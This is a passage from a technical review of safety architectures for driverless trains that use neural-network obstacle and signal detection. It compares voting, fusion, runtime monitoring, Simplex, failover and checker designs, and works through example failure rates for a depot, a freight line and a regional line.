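| Maximum confidence | Chose the middle result | 32.7% |
| Maximum confidence | Chose the worst result | 10.4% |
| Pixel majority | Better than the best network | 32.0% |
| Pixel majority | Between the best and the middle | 52.1% |
| Pixel majority | Between the middle and the worst | 15.3% |
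| Pixel majority | Worse than the worst network | 0.6% |

Maximum confidence voting cannot beat the best network, and it fails when a network is wrong but confident. In one dark tunnel, MobileNet–SegNet found no track but had a confidence of 1.0, so the rule selected its empty result, although the other two networks had found at least part of the track.

Pixel majority voting can correct errors that differ from network to network. In one image, each network marked a different false patch to the left of the track, and the vote removed them all. Where the vote did worse than the worst network, its overlap was at most 0.01 lower.

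Majority voting discards a distant piece of track if only one of the three networks detects it, and the obstacle detector may then treat a person standing there as being off the track. A more cautious rule would mark a pixel as track if any of the three networks did, but it would produce more false alarms from objects beside the line.

#### Rejecting doubtful results

The system also measures how far the networks agree:

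adjusted confidence = confidence of the combined result × average overlap between the networks

If the adjusted confidence is below 0.56, the system rejects the result and the train should slow down or stop. For example, three networks might produce a combined result with a confidence of 0.95. If the outputs of two networks overlap by 0.9 but the third overlaps with each of them by only 0.4, the average overlap is 0.57. This lowers the confidence to 0.54, so the system rejects the result.

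This check would have caught the tunnel error. An empty result has no overlap with the other two, so the average over the three pairs cannot exceed one third, well below the threshold. The check would not catch an error that all three networks share, such as following the wrong branch at a set of points, because they would then agree almost perfectly.

Jaß and Thomas chose a threshold of 0.56 because the curves for the average overlap of accepted results and the share of images accepted crossed there. They describe this as the best balance between safety and availability, but the crossing point is unrelated to the harm an error could do. Raising the threshold improved the average overlap only slightly, and they do not report what share of bad results the threshold rejects. They set this threshold and the one for individual pixels on the same images they used to measure the results, so the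 results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new images.

Overlap is a weak measure of safety, as Jaß and Thomas acknowledge. Distant track fills little of an image. On straight, level track, if the nearest visible point is 10 m ahead, everything beyond 100 m makes up 1% of the track's area in the image. A network could miss all of it and still score an overlap of 0.99, but a train with only 100 m of confirmed track should not exceed 42 km/h.

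The three networks also use the same camera and training data, so they differ only in structure. Jaß and Thomas want to add different sensors and datasets, and note that most of their test images were simple. The experiment is good evidence that combining networks can correct some errors and reveal others, but it does not provide a miss rate for a safety case.

### The safe.trAIn detector

The safe.trAIn project used a greater variety of detectors. Its architecture, described in *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), takes data from lidar, a camera, satellite positioning and a digital map. One of its three object detectors uses no AI. The other two are learned, one for detecting objects in general and one for detecting pedestrians and large objects. Other components find the track and the train's position. A fusion stage merges the results, another module determines which objects are obstacles, and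 monitors check the system while it runs.

The project calls these overlapping paths "non-conventional redundancies". Unlike duplicated channels, they use different sensors and algorithms, so one may detect what another misses. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report on the project by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, lists the abilities of each path in a matrix. Its diagram of the components is blurred for confidentiality, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether two paths share a component.

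The project's 1% limit on misses is a target for test scenarios with known correct answers, and Zeller does not report a measured value. In the earlier two-sensor example, the train would miss 1.9% of obstacles even if it braked whenever either sensor reported one, which exceeds the limit. A third detector that missed half of all obstacles would reduce this to 0.95% if its misses were independent of the others. Even a mediocre detector can therefore be worth adding if it tends to miss different obstacles, although it would add false alarms.

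The fusion was also supposed to account for each detector's uncertainty. Zeller describes this as partly implemented, and Zeller and Schnitzer list uncertainty among the concerns the project left open. The fusion weights therefore still need supporting evidence.

In one of the project's experiments, the team tested which visual concepts influenced a network's "obstacle" result, and "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" received identical scores. Zeller interprets this as a sign that the network was responding to something common to both scenes. If the network responds more to the surroundings than to the obstacle, its output is weaker evidence than its test results suggest, and a fusion algorithm would give it too much weight.

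A fusion stage does not automatically qualify a detector for a particular SIL. In *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the project report of the assessor TÜV Rheinland, Röhrig (2025) explains that no standard set of measures for machine learning corresponds to a given SIL. A developer has to prove for each application that the chosen measures are effective enough. The existing rules for the railway system as a whole still apply.

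According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, the TÜV organisations in the project assessed its safety concept. They started late because test data were missing, and the project never aimed for a complete safety case. The project tested its detector mainly in simulation.

### Fixed and onboard cameras for a shunting locomotive

Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe (2024) do claim a higher SIL from a combination of this kind. In *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems*, they analysed a locomotive that moves wagons around a yard with a driver on board. Its single-channel control system could not exceed SIL 2. They report that adding machine vision and extra monitoring by a separate safety device raises the whole system to SIL 3.

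The safety device monitors the control system by comparing its sequence of instructions with a stored reference, which serves as a virtual second channel. The system also compares what the cameras detect with what the control system reports, such as the state of a shunting signal. If both the control system and the vision system fail, the driver takes over.

The claim rests on a Markov model, with no test data. Shubinsky and colleagues label the state in which all three parts work as SIL 3, and the average time the system spends there is

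T = 1 / (failure rate of safety device + failure rate of control system + failure rate of vision)

The study assumes that the safety device fails once in 100 million hours. If the control system fails once in 100,000 hours and the vision system fails three times as often, the locomotive stays in this state for about 25,000 hours on average. That is a quarter of the control system's mean time to failure, in line with the study's claim of "over a quarter".

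The label is questionable because a SIL is a requirement for a safety function, including how engineers develop it, so a system does not reach SIL 3 just because all its parts are working.

A more serious problem is that the study assumes the monitoring detects nearly every failure. In the model, an undetected failure of the control system leads directly to the dangerous state. If the control system fails once in 100,000 hours and the monitoring detects 99% of failures, undetected failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, exactly the SIL 3 limit. With 90% detection, the rate is 10⁻⁶, the limit for SIL 2. The rise from SIL 2 to SIL 3 therefore depends on the detection rate, which the study does not measure.

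Shubinsky and colleagues also claim that the locomotive could run three times as long before a failure forces it to stop completely. That would improve availability, but it does not show that the locomotive would hit fewer people.

#### Comparing two views of the track

For automatic trains more generally, they propose comparing onboard cameras with fixed ones beside the track. Fixed cameras can cover places that are not visible from the driver's position, such as the far side of a curve, and send their results to the locomotive by radio. When both detect the same object, they often view it from opposite directions, so glare or an obstruction is less likely to affect both. Signals and masts at known positions can be used to test both sets of cameras regularly, with the same limits as testing on mapped buffer stops.

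The onboard detector would use a low threshold and so err towards false alarms. An operator in a control centre would examine the picture and let the locomotive continue if the obstacle was only a plastic bag. This makes the operator safety-critical. With the lowest threshold in the earlier example, only about one alarm in 70 would be real, and an operator who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may dismiss the real one too. The operator also depends on a good radio link.

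In the study's own calculations, the second set of cameras brings little benefit. With no bad weather and near-perfect fault detection, the rate of dangerous failures approaches half the failure rate of the machine vision. If the vision failed once in 100,000 hours, the system would have 5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which meets only SIL 1. Shubinsky and colleagues therefore conclude that the machine vision itself must meet SIL 4, far above the level that Thomas and Conrad expect a learned component to reach.

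## Choosing an architecture for a fully automated line

None of the six designs protects a train against everything that can go wrong with its automation. Some limit how the train drives, some help it find obstacles, and others determine what happens when a part fails. Comparing how the designs handle the same failures shows these differences.

### Three failures

Suppose a driverless train is running at 80 km/h, the speed limit on its stretch of open line. Its ATO uses machine learning, and a neural network analyses camera images of the track.

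#### The driving function commands excessive speed

If ATO suddenly commands 110 km/h, ATP in a Doer-Checker design compares the train's speed with the permitted speed and applies the brakes. In a Simplex design, the switching logic predicts that the command would take the train past its boundary and gives control to the safety controller, which can keep the train moving at a permitted speed.

The other four designs contribute little. A runtime monitor on the obstacle detector does not check driving commands. Failover happens only if something detects that ATO is faulty, and a timer cannot do that here. Two-out-of-two detection and fusion only report obstacles.

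ATP does not protect against errors in the information it uses. If nobody has entered a temporary limit of 40 km/h for damaged track, ATP still permits 80 km/h. If sliding wheels make the measured speed too low, ATP may brake too late.

#### The network misses a person

If a person is standing on the track 400 m ahead in daylight and the network reports clear track, ATP does not react, because a movement authority does not account for people. A checker would help only if it required evidence of clear track, such as a lidar certificate, and lidar points are probably too sparse at 400 m. The Simplex switching logic receives "clear track" as part of its state, so it does not switch. No component reports a fault, so failover does not happen. A runtime monitor raises an alarm only if the missed detection coincides with something it can measure, such as an unstable output.

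Two-out-of-two detection can stop the train if the second channel detects the person. A fused detector also uses that result, but "clear track" results from the other detectors can outweigh it.

A person whom every channel misses remains unprotected. No onboard architecture can protect someone who steps onto the track when the train is already too close to stop.

#### The camera degrades in fog

Fog gradually reduces the distance at which the camera reliably shows a person from 700 m to 150 m. ATP supervises speed as before. A checker that requires lidar certificates stops the train once too few lidar points reach the stopping distance. A Simplex design slows the train if the detector reports its shorter range. With the braking values assumed earlier, the train can travel at up to 53 km/h and still stop within 150 m.

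Runtime monitoring works best in fog, because fog changes the whole image. The monitor's alarm can trigger failover to a slower mode or a remote driver, although the fog may also obscure that driver's view. A second camera would add little to a 2oo2 detector. Radar would detect some obstacles that the camera misses, but a 2oo2 detector using both could not confirm clear track beyond 150 m. A fused detector can give the radar more weight, provided its algorithm has the right weights for fog.

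*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines how well common aircraft designs suit learned components. In one variant, the monitor has its own sensor to detect conditions known to degrade the network. A train could use a visibility meter, but the method covers only conditions that engineers have identified in advance.

They are more sceptical of value overriding, which replaces an uncertain estimate with a worst-case value. For example, a train might use a visibility of 50 m whenever its network's uncertainty is high. This method fails when the network is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. Some versions also allow more uncertainty in low-risk situations, but recognising such a situation is itself a perception problem.

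Thin fog remains the hardest case, because a monitor may not notice it before it hides a distant person.

### The six designs compared

The table treats each design on its own, with the learned component in its usual place.

| Criterion | Doer-Checker | Simplex | Runtime monitoring | Failover | 2oo2 detection | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part that performs | Doer | High-performance controller | Learned detector | Primary system | Both channels | All detectors |
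| Part that protects | Checker | Switching logic and safety controller | Monitor and the reaction to its alarms | Fault detection, switch and backup | Second channel and voter | Other detectors, through the combining rule |
| What needs high integrity | Checker, its inputs and its path to the brakes | Switching logic, safety controller and state data | Monitor, as far as the safety case relies on it | Fault detection, switch and final stop | Voter and the pair's joint miss rate | Combining rule, weights and threshold |
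| Independent information needed | Limits and position, or proof of clear track | Correct state and a valid boundary | Operating conditions, map or training record | Signs of failure, and separate sensors for the backup | A second view that misses different obstacles | Different sensors with known error rates |
| Exposure to common causes | Shared sensors or position data | A wrong state misleads the logic and both controllers | Inputs that mislead both network and monitor | Fog or dirt on shared cameras | Fog, shared training data, hard obstacles | The same, plus poor alignment |
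| False stops | Few for speed, many if the check is crude | Depends on the safety margin | Many with the monitors tested so far | Some, from false fault reports | Nearly the sum of both channels' | Adjustable, but fewer stops mean more misses |
| Continuing after a fault | Not without a backup | Yes, under the safety controller | Not by itself | Yes, if the backup can drive | No, except briefly under a special rule | Yes, with fewer sensors and new weights |
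| Evidence an assessor can check | Rules, code and proofs | Boundary calculation and switching tests | Share of misses caught in tests | Tests with deliberate faults | Obstacles that both channels miss | Error rates for each sensor and condition |
| Effort after retraining | Small if the checker has no learned part | Small if the state data do not depend on the network | Retest network and monitor together | Retest fault detection | Remeasure joint misses | Remeasure weights and threshold |

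The designs that are easiest to verify protect best against a bad driving command. They also need little new work after retraining, provided the learned component stays outside automatic train protection (ATP). If ATP uses a neural network's output to determine whether the track is clear, retraining the network changes ATP's input, and the old evidence no longer covers that input.

Even with a good checker, the doer must still meet some requirements. Aviation grades development rigour from level A, the strictest, to level E. According to Fenn and colleagues, when the protective parts must meet level A, current practice still requires at least level C for the learned function. The checker must also detect every failure of that function under all operating conditions, and no such failure may disable the checker. They think separation could meet the last condition but are unsure whether a neural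 network can meet the other two.

### Why the designs are layers

Engineers learned early in the use of software on aircraft that simple designs are rarely enough on their own. A monitor can disconnect a wrong output, but the aircraft then loses the function. A backup can restore the function, but in the simplest arrangement the primary system has to detect its own failure, which neural networks do poorly. Fenn and colleagues report that industry soon combined monitors with backups. Official guidance lists eleven principles for fail-safe aircraft and suggests that a design will usually need at least two.

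The same reasoning applies to a train. Two-out-of-two detection cannot limit speed, and ATP cannot find people, so choosing one instead of the other would leave a hazard uncovered. The designs fit together in the following way:

1. Two detection channels with different sensors examine the track. Fusion can combine sensors within a channel, for instance a camera and a radar.
2. A voter passes on the shorter of the two distances that the channels have confirmed clear.
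3. A runtime monitor rejects results from conditions in which the detectors are unreliable, so those results confirm no new track.
4. A conventional module in ATP calculates the highest permitted speed from the confirmed distance and the movement authority. It acts as checker and Simplex switch, and overrides ATO when necessary.
5. If the channels stop confirming track for too long, failover selects a slower mode, a remote driver or a stop.

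If camera and radar data are fused before the vote and both channels use the result, an alignment error can make both channels place a person who is on the track beside it. Keeping the channels' sensors separate until the vote avoids this, and also prevents the fusion rule within one channel from suppressing an obstacle report from the other.

Some combinations of protections add less safety than they appear to. Suppose a camera network misses 100 of 10,000 obstacles, 60 of them in fog. A monitor detects the fog in all 60 cases, and a radar channel detects 90 of the 100 missed obstacles. If the two protections worked independently, four misses would remain. But if the radar detects all 60 obstacles in fog and 30 of the 40 in clear weather, ten misses remain, the same number as with the radar alone.

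Aviation developers may use a given protection only once to justify less rigorous development. Railways should apply the same rule. If engineers have built ATO to a lower SIL because ATP supervises it, they should not lower its requirements again for the same reason.

Switching between detectors according to the weather does not provide redundancy. Fenn and colleagues discuss a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses neural networks in most situations and a conventional lookup table where the networks perform poorly. The system relies on only one of them at any moment, so each must meet the full requirement. Likewise, if a train used a camera by day and lidar by night, each would have to meet the full requirement.

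Detectors usually resize and normalise images before analysing them. Giving the monitor the same processed images could save computing time, but an error in the processing could then cause errors in both the detector and its monitor. Engineers would have to build the processing software to the same standard as the monitor or give the monitor the original images.

Another addition enlarges the box that a network draws around each object by an amount calculated from the network's measured accuracy. On a train, this could prevent the system from placing someone beside the track when they are partly on it. But it cannot help when the network misses a person, because there is no box to enlarge.

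### An order for making the choice

A railway could start with a design and then look for arguments that it is safe enough. Starting with the line makes it less likely that engineers will buy redundancy against the wrong failure:

1. **Hazard.** Name the accident and the error that leads to it. Excessive speed calls for ATP, and a missed obstacle calls for another source of information about the track.
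2. **Target.** Decide how often the error may happen, and estimate how often the train will meet a dangerous obstacle.
3. **Safe state.** Find out where the train can stop safely. If it can stop anywhere, it needs no backup that keeps driving. A long tunnel requires one for at least a few minutes.
4. **Independent information.** List what the railway knows without the network, for example from maps, fences, lineside detectors or another type of sensor. If nothing else can reveal a missed person, a voter or switch will not reduce the misses.
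5. **Availability.** Count the stops that false alarms and faults would cause. This determines whether the railway can afford strict voting and how much it needs failover.
6. **Evidence.** Calculate how many tests would prove the design, and who could stage them. If that number is impractical, return to the beginning and change the line, usually by lowering the speed or keeping more people off the track.

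Engineers should think about evidence throughout the design, even though it comes last in the list. Thomas and Conrad recommend writing the safety case alongside the design and using it to decide between variants. In *Safety First*, a set of slides for an industry event in Detroit, the practitioner Lauthier (2026) also says the certification strategy should shape the architecture from the concept stage.

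### Three lines

The following examples use the same target of at most one dangerous miss in ten million hours. The obstacle frequencies are assumed, and a real railway would have to measure them.

| | Closed depot | Low-speed freight line | Open regional line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 40 km/h | 50 km/h | 120 km/h |
| Deceleration and reaction time | 0.9 m/s², 2 s | 0.5 m/s², 5 s | 0.9 m/s², 2 s |
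| Stopping distance | 91 m | 262 m | 684 m |
| One dangerous obstacle per | 100,000 train-hours | 10,000 train-hours | 1,000 train-hours |
| Share of obstacles the system may miss | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Tests without a miss, for 95% confidence | About 300 | About 3,000 | About 30,000 |

#### A closed depot at 40 km/h

The trains in this depot carry no passengers, and only trained staff are allowed on the tracks. Without further protection, a train would encounter a person on the track once every 1,000 hours. Gates that stop all trains in a zone when opened prevent 99% of these encounters, which gives the figure in the table. A train can stop anywhere in the depot, and someone can walk to it within minutes.

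These assumptions support ATP with a single conventional obstacle detector, perhaps using lidar, that triggers a stop for any object on the track. A person in the control room then checks the scene and releases the train. The depot needs no learned component for safety, and AutomatedTrain used none at the same speed. Lowering the limit to 25 km/h would shorten the stopping distance to 41 m and make detection easier.

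The gates contribute more to safety than the detector. If staff wedged them open, encounters would return to one every 1,000 hours, and the detector would have to miss no more than 0.01% of obstacles instead of 1%. The railway would therefore have to monitor the gates as carefully as the trains.

Higgins (2026), in *Waldenburg Railway becomes first Swiss line to operate semi-automated GoA2 trains*, reports that BLT, which operates this small Swiss railway, intends to start GoA 4 operation at its new Waldenburg depot by the end of 2026. There seems to be no public report yet that this has begun. The trains use a digital control system from Stadler that limits their speed and exchanges data directly with trackside equipment. The plan supports automating a closed site first, but Higgins does not mention obstacle detection in the depot, so the plan provides no evidence for a learned detector.

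#### A low-speed freight line

This line has some level crossings and no long tunnels, and its trains carry no passengers or dangerous goods. A train can stop almost anywhere, although it should avoid blocking a level crossing. Its brakes respond more slowly than a passenger train's because the brake command travels through an air pipe along the whole length of the train.

The assumptions support using ATP with 2oo2 detection by a camera and a lidar. The train stops when the two channels disagree, and a remote driver can move it once it has stopped. If the lidar confirms only 200 m of track, the train must slow to 43 km/h. A 60 km journey without stops would then take 84 minutes instead of 72, which a freight operator might well accept.

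The detection target is harder to meet. If each channel misses 1% of obstacles and a tenth of those misses share a cause, the pair has about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, slightly more than the target allows. Lineside detectors at the level crossings could bring the rate within the target by preventing half of the encounters. But if each channel missed 2%, the lowest rate that Gleirscher and colleagues found in published results, the pair would still exceed the target with the lineside detectors, at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour.

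If each channel raises one false alarm in 1,000 hours, ten trains that each run 4,000 hours a year would stop unnecessarily about 80 times a year. That rate looks manageable, so the line can keep strict voting rather than use fusion and accept more misses.

Practical experience with freight is still limited. Thibault, Mostacchi and colleagues (2025) report in *Yard to station automatic movement system analysis*, a study for Europe's Rail, that the French railway SNCF tested obstacle detection and signal recognition on freight trains. They also write that restricted routes, a limited range of obstacles and high costs constrain such trials. A railway would probably need a test track to stage 3,000 encounters.

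#### An open regional line at 120 km/h

Passengers wait beside this line, cars cross it, and some trains pass through tunnels. Obstacles are ten times as frequent as on the freight line. When a train is running at full speed, the detectors must find a person almost 700 m away, which rules out most lidar.

If two channels each missed 1% of dangerous obstacles and a tenth of those misses were common to both, they would produce about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses per hour, roughly ten times the target. To meet the target, each channel could miss only about 0.1%, a twentieth of the rate in the best published results. Normal service would take too long to supply the evidence. Fifty trains each running 5,000 hours a year would meet 250 dangerous obstacles annually, so collecting 30,000 encounters would take 120 years.

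On these assumptions, the evidence does not yet support unattended running at 120 km/h. *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain* similarly distinguishes ATO with ETCS, which covers safety at the technical level, from perception in open surroundings, which remains a challenge. The railway could keep its drivers and run at GoA 2 while the detectors collect data in the background. It could also start GoA 4 at a lower speed that suits the sensors, on sections where fences keep people out.

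Swiss authorities approved GoA 2 operation on the 13 km Waldenburg line in December 2025. Swissinfo's *Die Waldenburgerbahn fährt neu teilautomatisiert durchs Baselbiet* reports that the driver still brakes for obstacles and recognises emergencies. BLT aims for full automation from 2030.

An unattended regional train would need all the layers. Detection would need at least two kinds of long-range sensor, as well as lineside equipment at crossings and platforms. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain sensor set* requires the sensors and software to match a human driver and to keep working in heavy rain, fog, snow and darkness. It says that no system on the market is designed to do this on such a scale.

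The train would also need to keep running for a few minutes after a fault so that it could leave a tunnel. *Fault detection isolation identification and recovery methods for perception systems* (2026) argues for predictive maintenance as a step towards such fail-operational systems, because unplanned repairs disrupt traffic. If a depot can replace a camera whose image is slowly getting worse, the train will need its backup less often. Predictive maintenance does not help with sudden fog, which affects new cameras too.

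### A design for the route from depot to station

Thibault and colleagues designed a more limited GoA 4 system that takes an empty train from the depot exit to the platform, over at most 10 km at up to 60 km/h. A depot driver starts the system and gets off. The line has no ETCS, so the train must read the lineside signals with a camera.

The design contains several of the layers already described:

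1. The train approaches a signal whose position is in its database and starts looking for it.
2. One neural network finds the rails, another finds the signal's housing, and a further one finds the lamps that are lit.
3. The software combines up to 70 results over 7 seconds, which filters out brief errors and allows it to recognise flashing lights.
4. A conventional check compares the result with the list of indications that this signal can show.
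5. If the result is not on the list, a protection module with a high SIL applies the emergency brakes.
6. A traffic manager looks at the image and tells the train what the signal shows.

The check in the fourth step is simple to verify, but it catches only readings that the signal cannot show. If the network mistakes "stop" for "proceed" and the signal can show both, the check accepts the wrong reading. The list also cannot reveal that the network has failed to detect a person. The study excludes collisions with obstacles, accidents at level crossings and all movements inside the depot, so a railway would need other protection for these.

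Fog could also make the 7-second window too long. The model assumes that the camera must detect a signal from at least 20 m in poor weather. After a warning signal, the train approaches the next one at 15 km/h and covers 29 m in 7 seconds. If the software needed the whole window, the train would pass the signal before the software produced a result. Thibault and colleagues present these values as modelling assumptions, not as requirements for a real train, but the example shows why a filter's delay must be short enough for the sensor's range.

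The traffic manager provides the failover by examining pictures of signals when readings are doubtful. The study treats this review as safety-related because the picture must come from the right train and signal. It assumes one departure every 4 minutes. If each journey passes ten signals and 1% of readings are doubtful, the manager has to examine one or two pictures an hour. Thibault and colleagues note that their network has difficulty finding signal housings in rain. If rain raised the share of doubtful readings to 10%, each journey would include one stop on average, and the manager would have to judge 15 pictures an hour.

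The study lists alternatives, such as controlling the speed remotely or using ETCS instead of reading lineside signals, and gives brief reasons for rejecting some of them. It leaves a detailed assessment to future work. The published design therefore shows how the layers can fit together, but not that this arrangement is better than the others.

### Methods for comparing variants

Even a short list of options produces many possible designs. With a choice of three sets of sensors, four detectors and three ways of combining results, plus an optional monitor, there are 72. Engineers can assess a few by hand but may overlook a better one.

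*Product Line Engineering Applied to Perception System Architectures for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Jaß, 2024) addresses this problem with a method manufacturers use for families of related products. Engineers describe the common parts once, then define what may vary. Thomas and Conrad explain that combining this method with a safety assessment of each variant makes a large search more efficient.

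The ranking will be only as reliable as the failure data behind it. Suppose one variant has a calculated miss rate of 0.01%, based on the assumption that its channels fail independently, and another has a measured rate of 0.1%. A search that compares only the numbers will choose the first. Thomas and Conrad therefore want engineers to state how uncertain each argument in the safety case is and to consider that uncertainty when choosing. They might then choose the second variant, or decide to test whether the first one's channels fail independently.

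Fenn and colleagues start with individual patterns and ask what each would require of its parts. They also describe general trade-off methods, in which engineers choose and weight criteria such as safety and reliability, then score every option in several scenarios. Such scores can mislead if good availability compensates for poor safety. For example, with weights of 50% for safety, 30% for availability and 20% for cost, an option with scores of 4, 10 and 10 gets 7.0 points, while a safer option with scores of 9, 5 and 4 gets 6.8. Every option should therefore have to meet the safety target before scoring begins.

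They conclude that the established aviation patterns remain valid in principle for learned components, but need changes because neural networks fail differently from conventional software. They recommend a catalogue of patterns, each with a method for assessing it and a template for the safety argument. No such catalogue existed for aviation when they wrote.

Lauthier offers four strategies for certifying AI in rail vehicles, with brief notes on each:

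- **Safety-caged AI.** The learned component only advises, and a certified control system supervises it.
- **Continuous monitoring.** The operator freezes the network before service, watches for gradual changes in its performance and defines when it needs a new certificate.
- **Diverse redundancy.** Separate teams develop channels with different hardware, models and training data.
- **Qualified platforms.** The software runs on hardware and operating systems that already have safety certificates.

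This is a practitioner's opinion, without test results or failure rates. But the last strategy draws attention to a problem that comparisons of architectures often leave out, which is that a promising design may have no approved computer to run on. Lauthier writes that certified railway computers do not yet support AI and suggests looking at computers certified to the highest level for cars. The tools for training and deploying networks also lack the qualification that railway standards require.

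#### Where they disagree

The sources disagree most about whether safety may depend on a learned component. Lauthier's cage gives the component a non-vital role, as in a driver-assistance system under a SIL 4 ATP. Thomas and Conrad expect it to contribute to safety and want the architecture to compensate for its weaknesses. The cage is the better choice for driving commands, because ATP can supervise them completely. It works for obstacle detection on an open line only while a driver is there to act on the warnings. An unattended train has no driver, so its obstacle detector becomes part of the protection.

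They also disagree about parallel channels. Thomas and Conrad's solutions include different learned components whose results go to a voter or are merged. Lauthier warns that the logic that decides between the channels becomes safety-critical and limits the best-performing model. Fenn and colleagues add that if this logic has to decide under uncertainty, it may become as hard to verify as the network itself. This objection is strong against complicated fusion but much weaker against a 2oo2 voter, which only has to pass on the shorter distance. The voter still limits the better channel, but on a railway this mostly causes delay.

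Opinions on monitoring also differ. Thomas and Conrad list out-of-distribution checks as a way to compensate for a network's limits. Fenn and colleagues object that many such monitors are themselves learned, and that monitors for surprises within familiar conditions are difficult to specify and build. Lauthier's form of monitoring avoids part of this difficulty because it looks for slow changes over the system's life. It could reveal that a network has become worse since a railway installed new signal lamps, but it would not stop the train when the network fails to detect a person.

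The methods require different amounts of operating experience. Car manufacturers can use data from large fleets to argue that a system is proven in use. Lauthier points out that railways buy small numbers of trains, often adapted to one site. A comparison method that needs precise failure rates may therefore suit a large national programme. A small railway will have to rely more on restricting the line and choosing parts whose behaviour an assessor can check directly.
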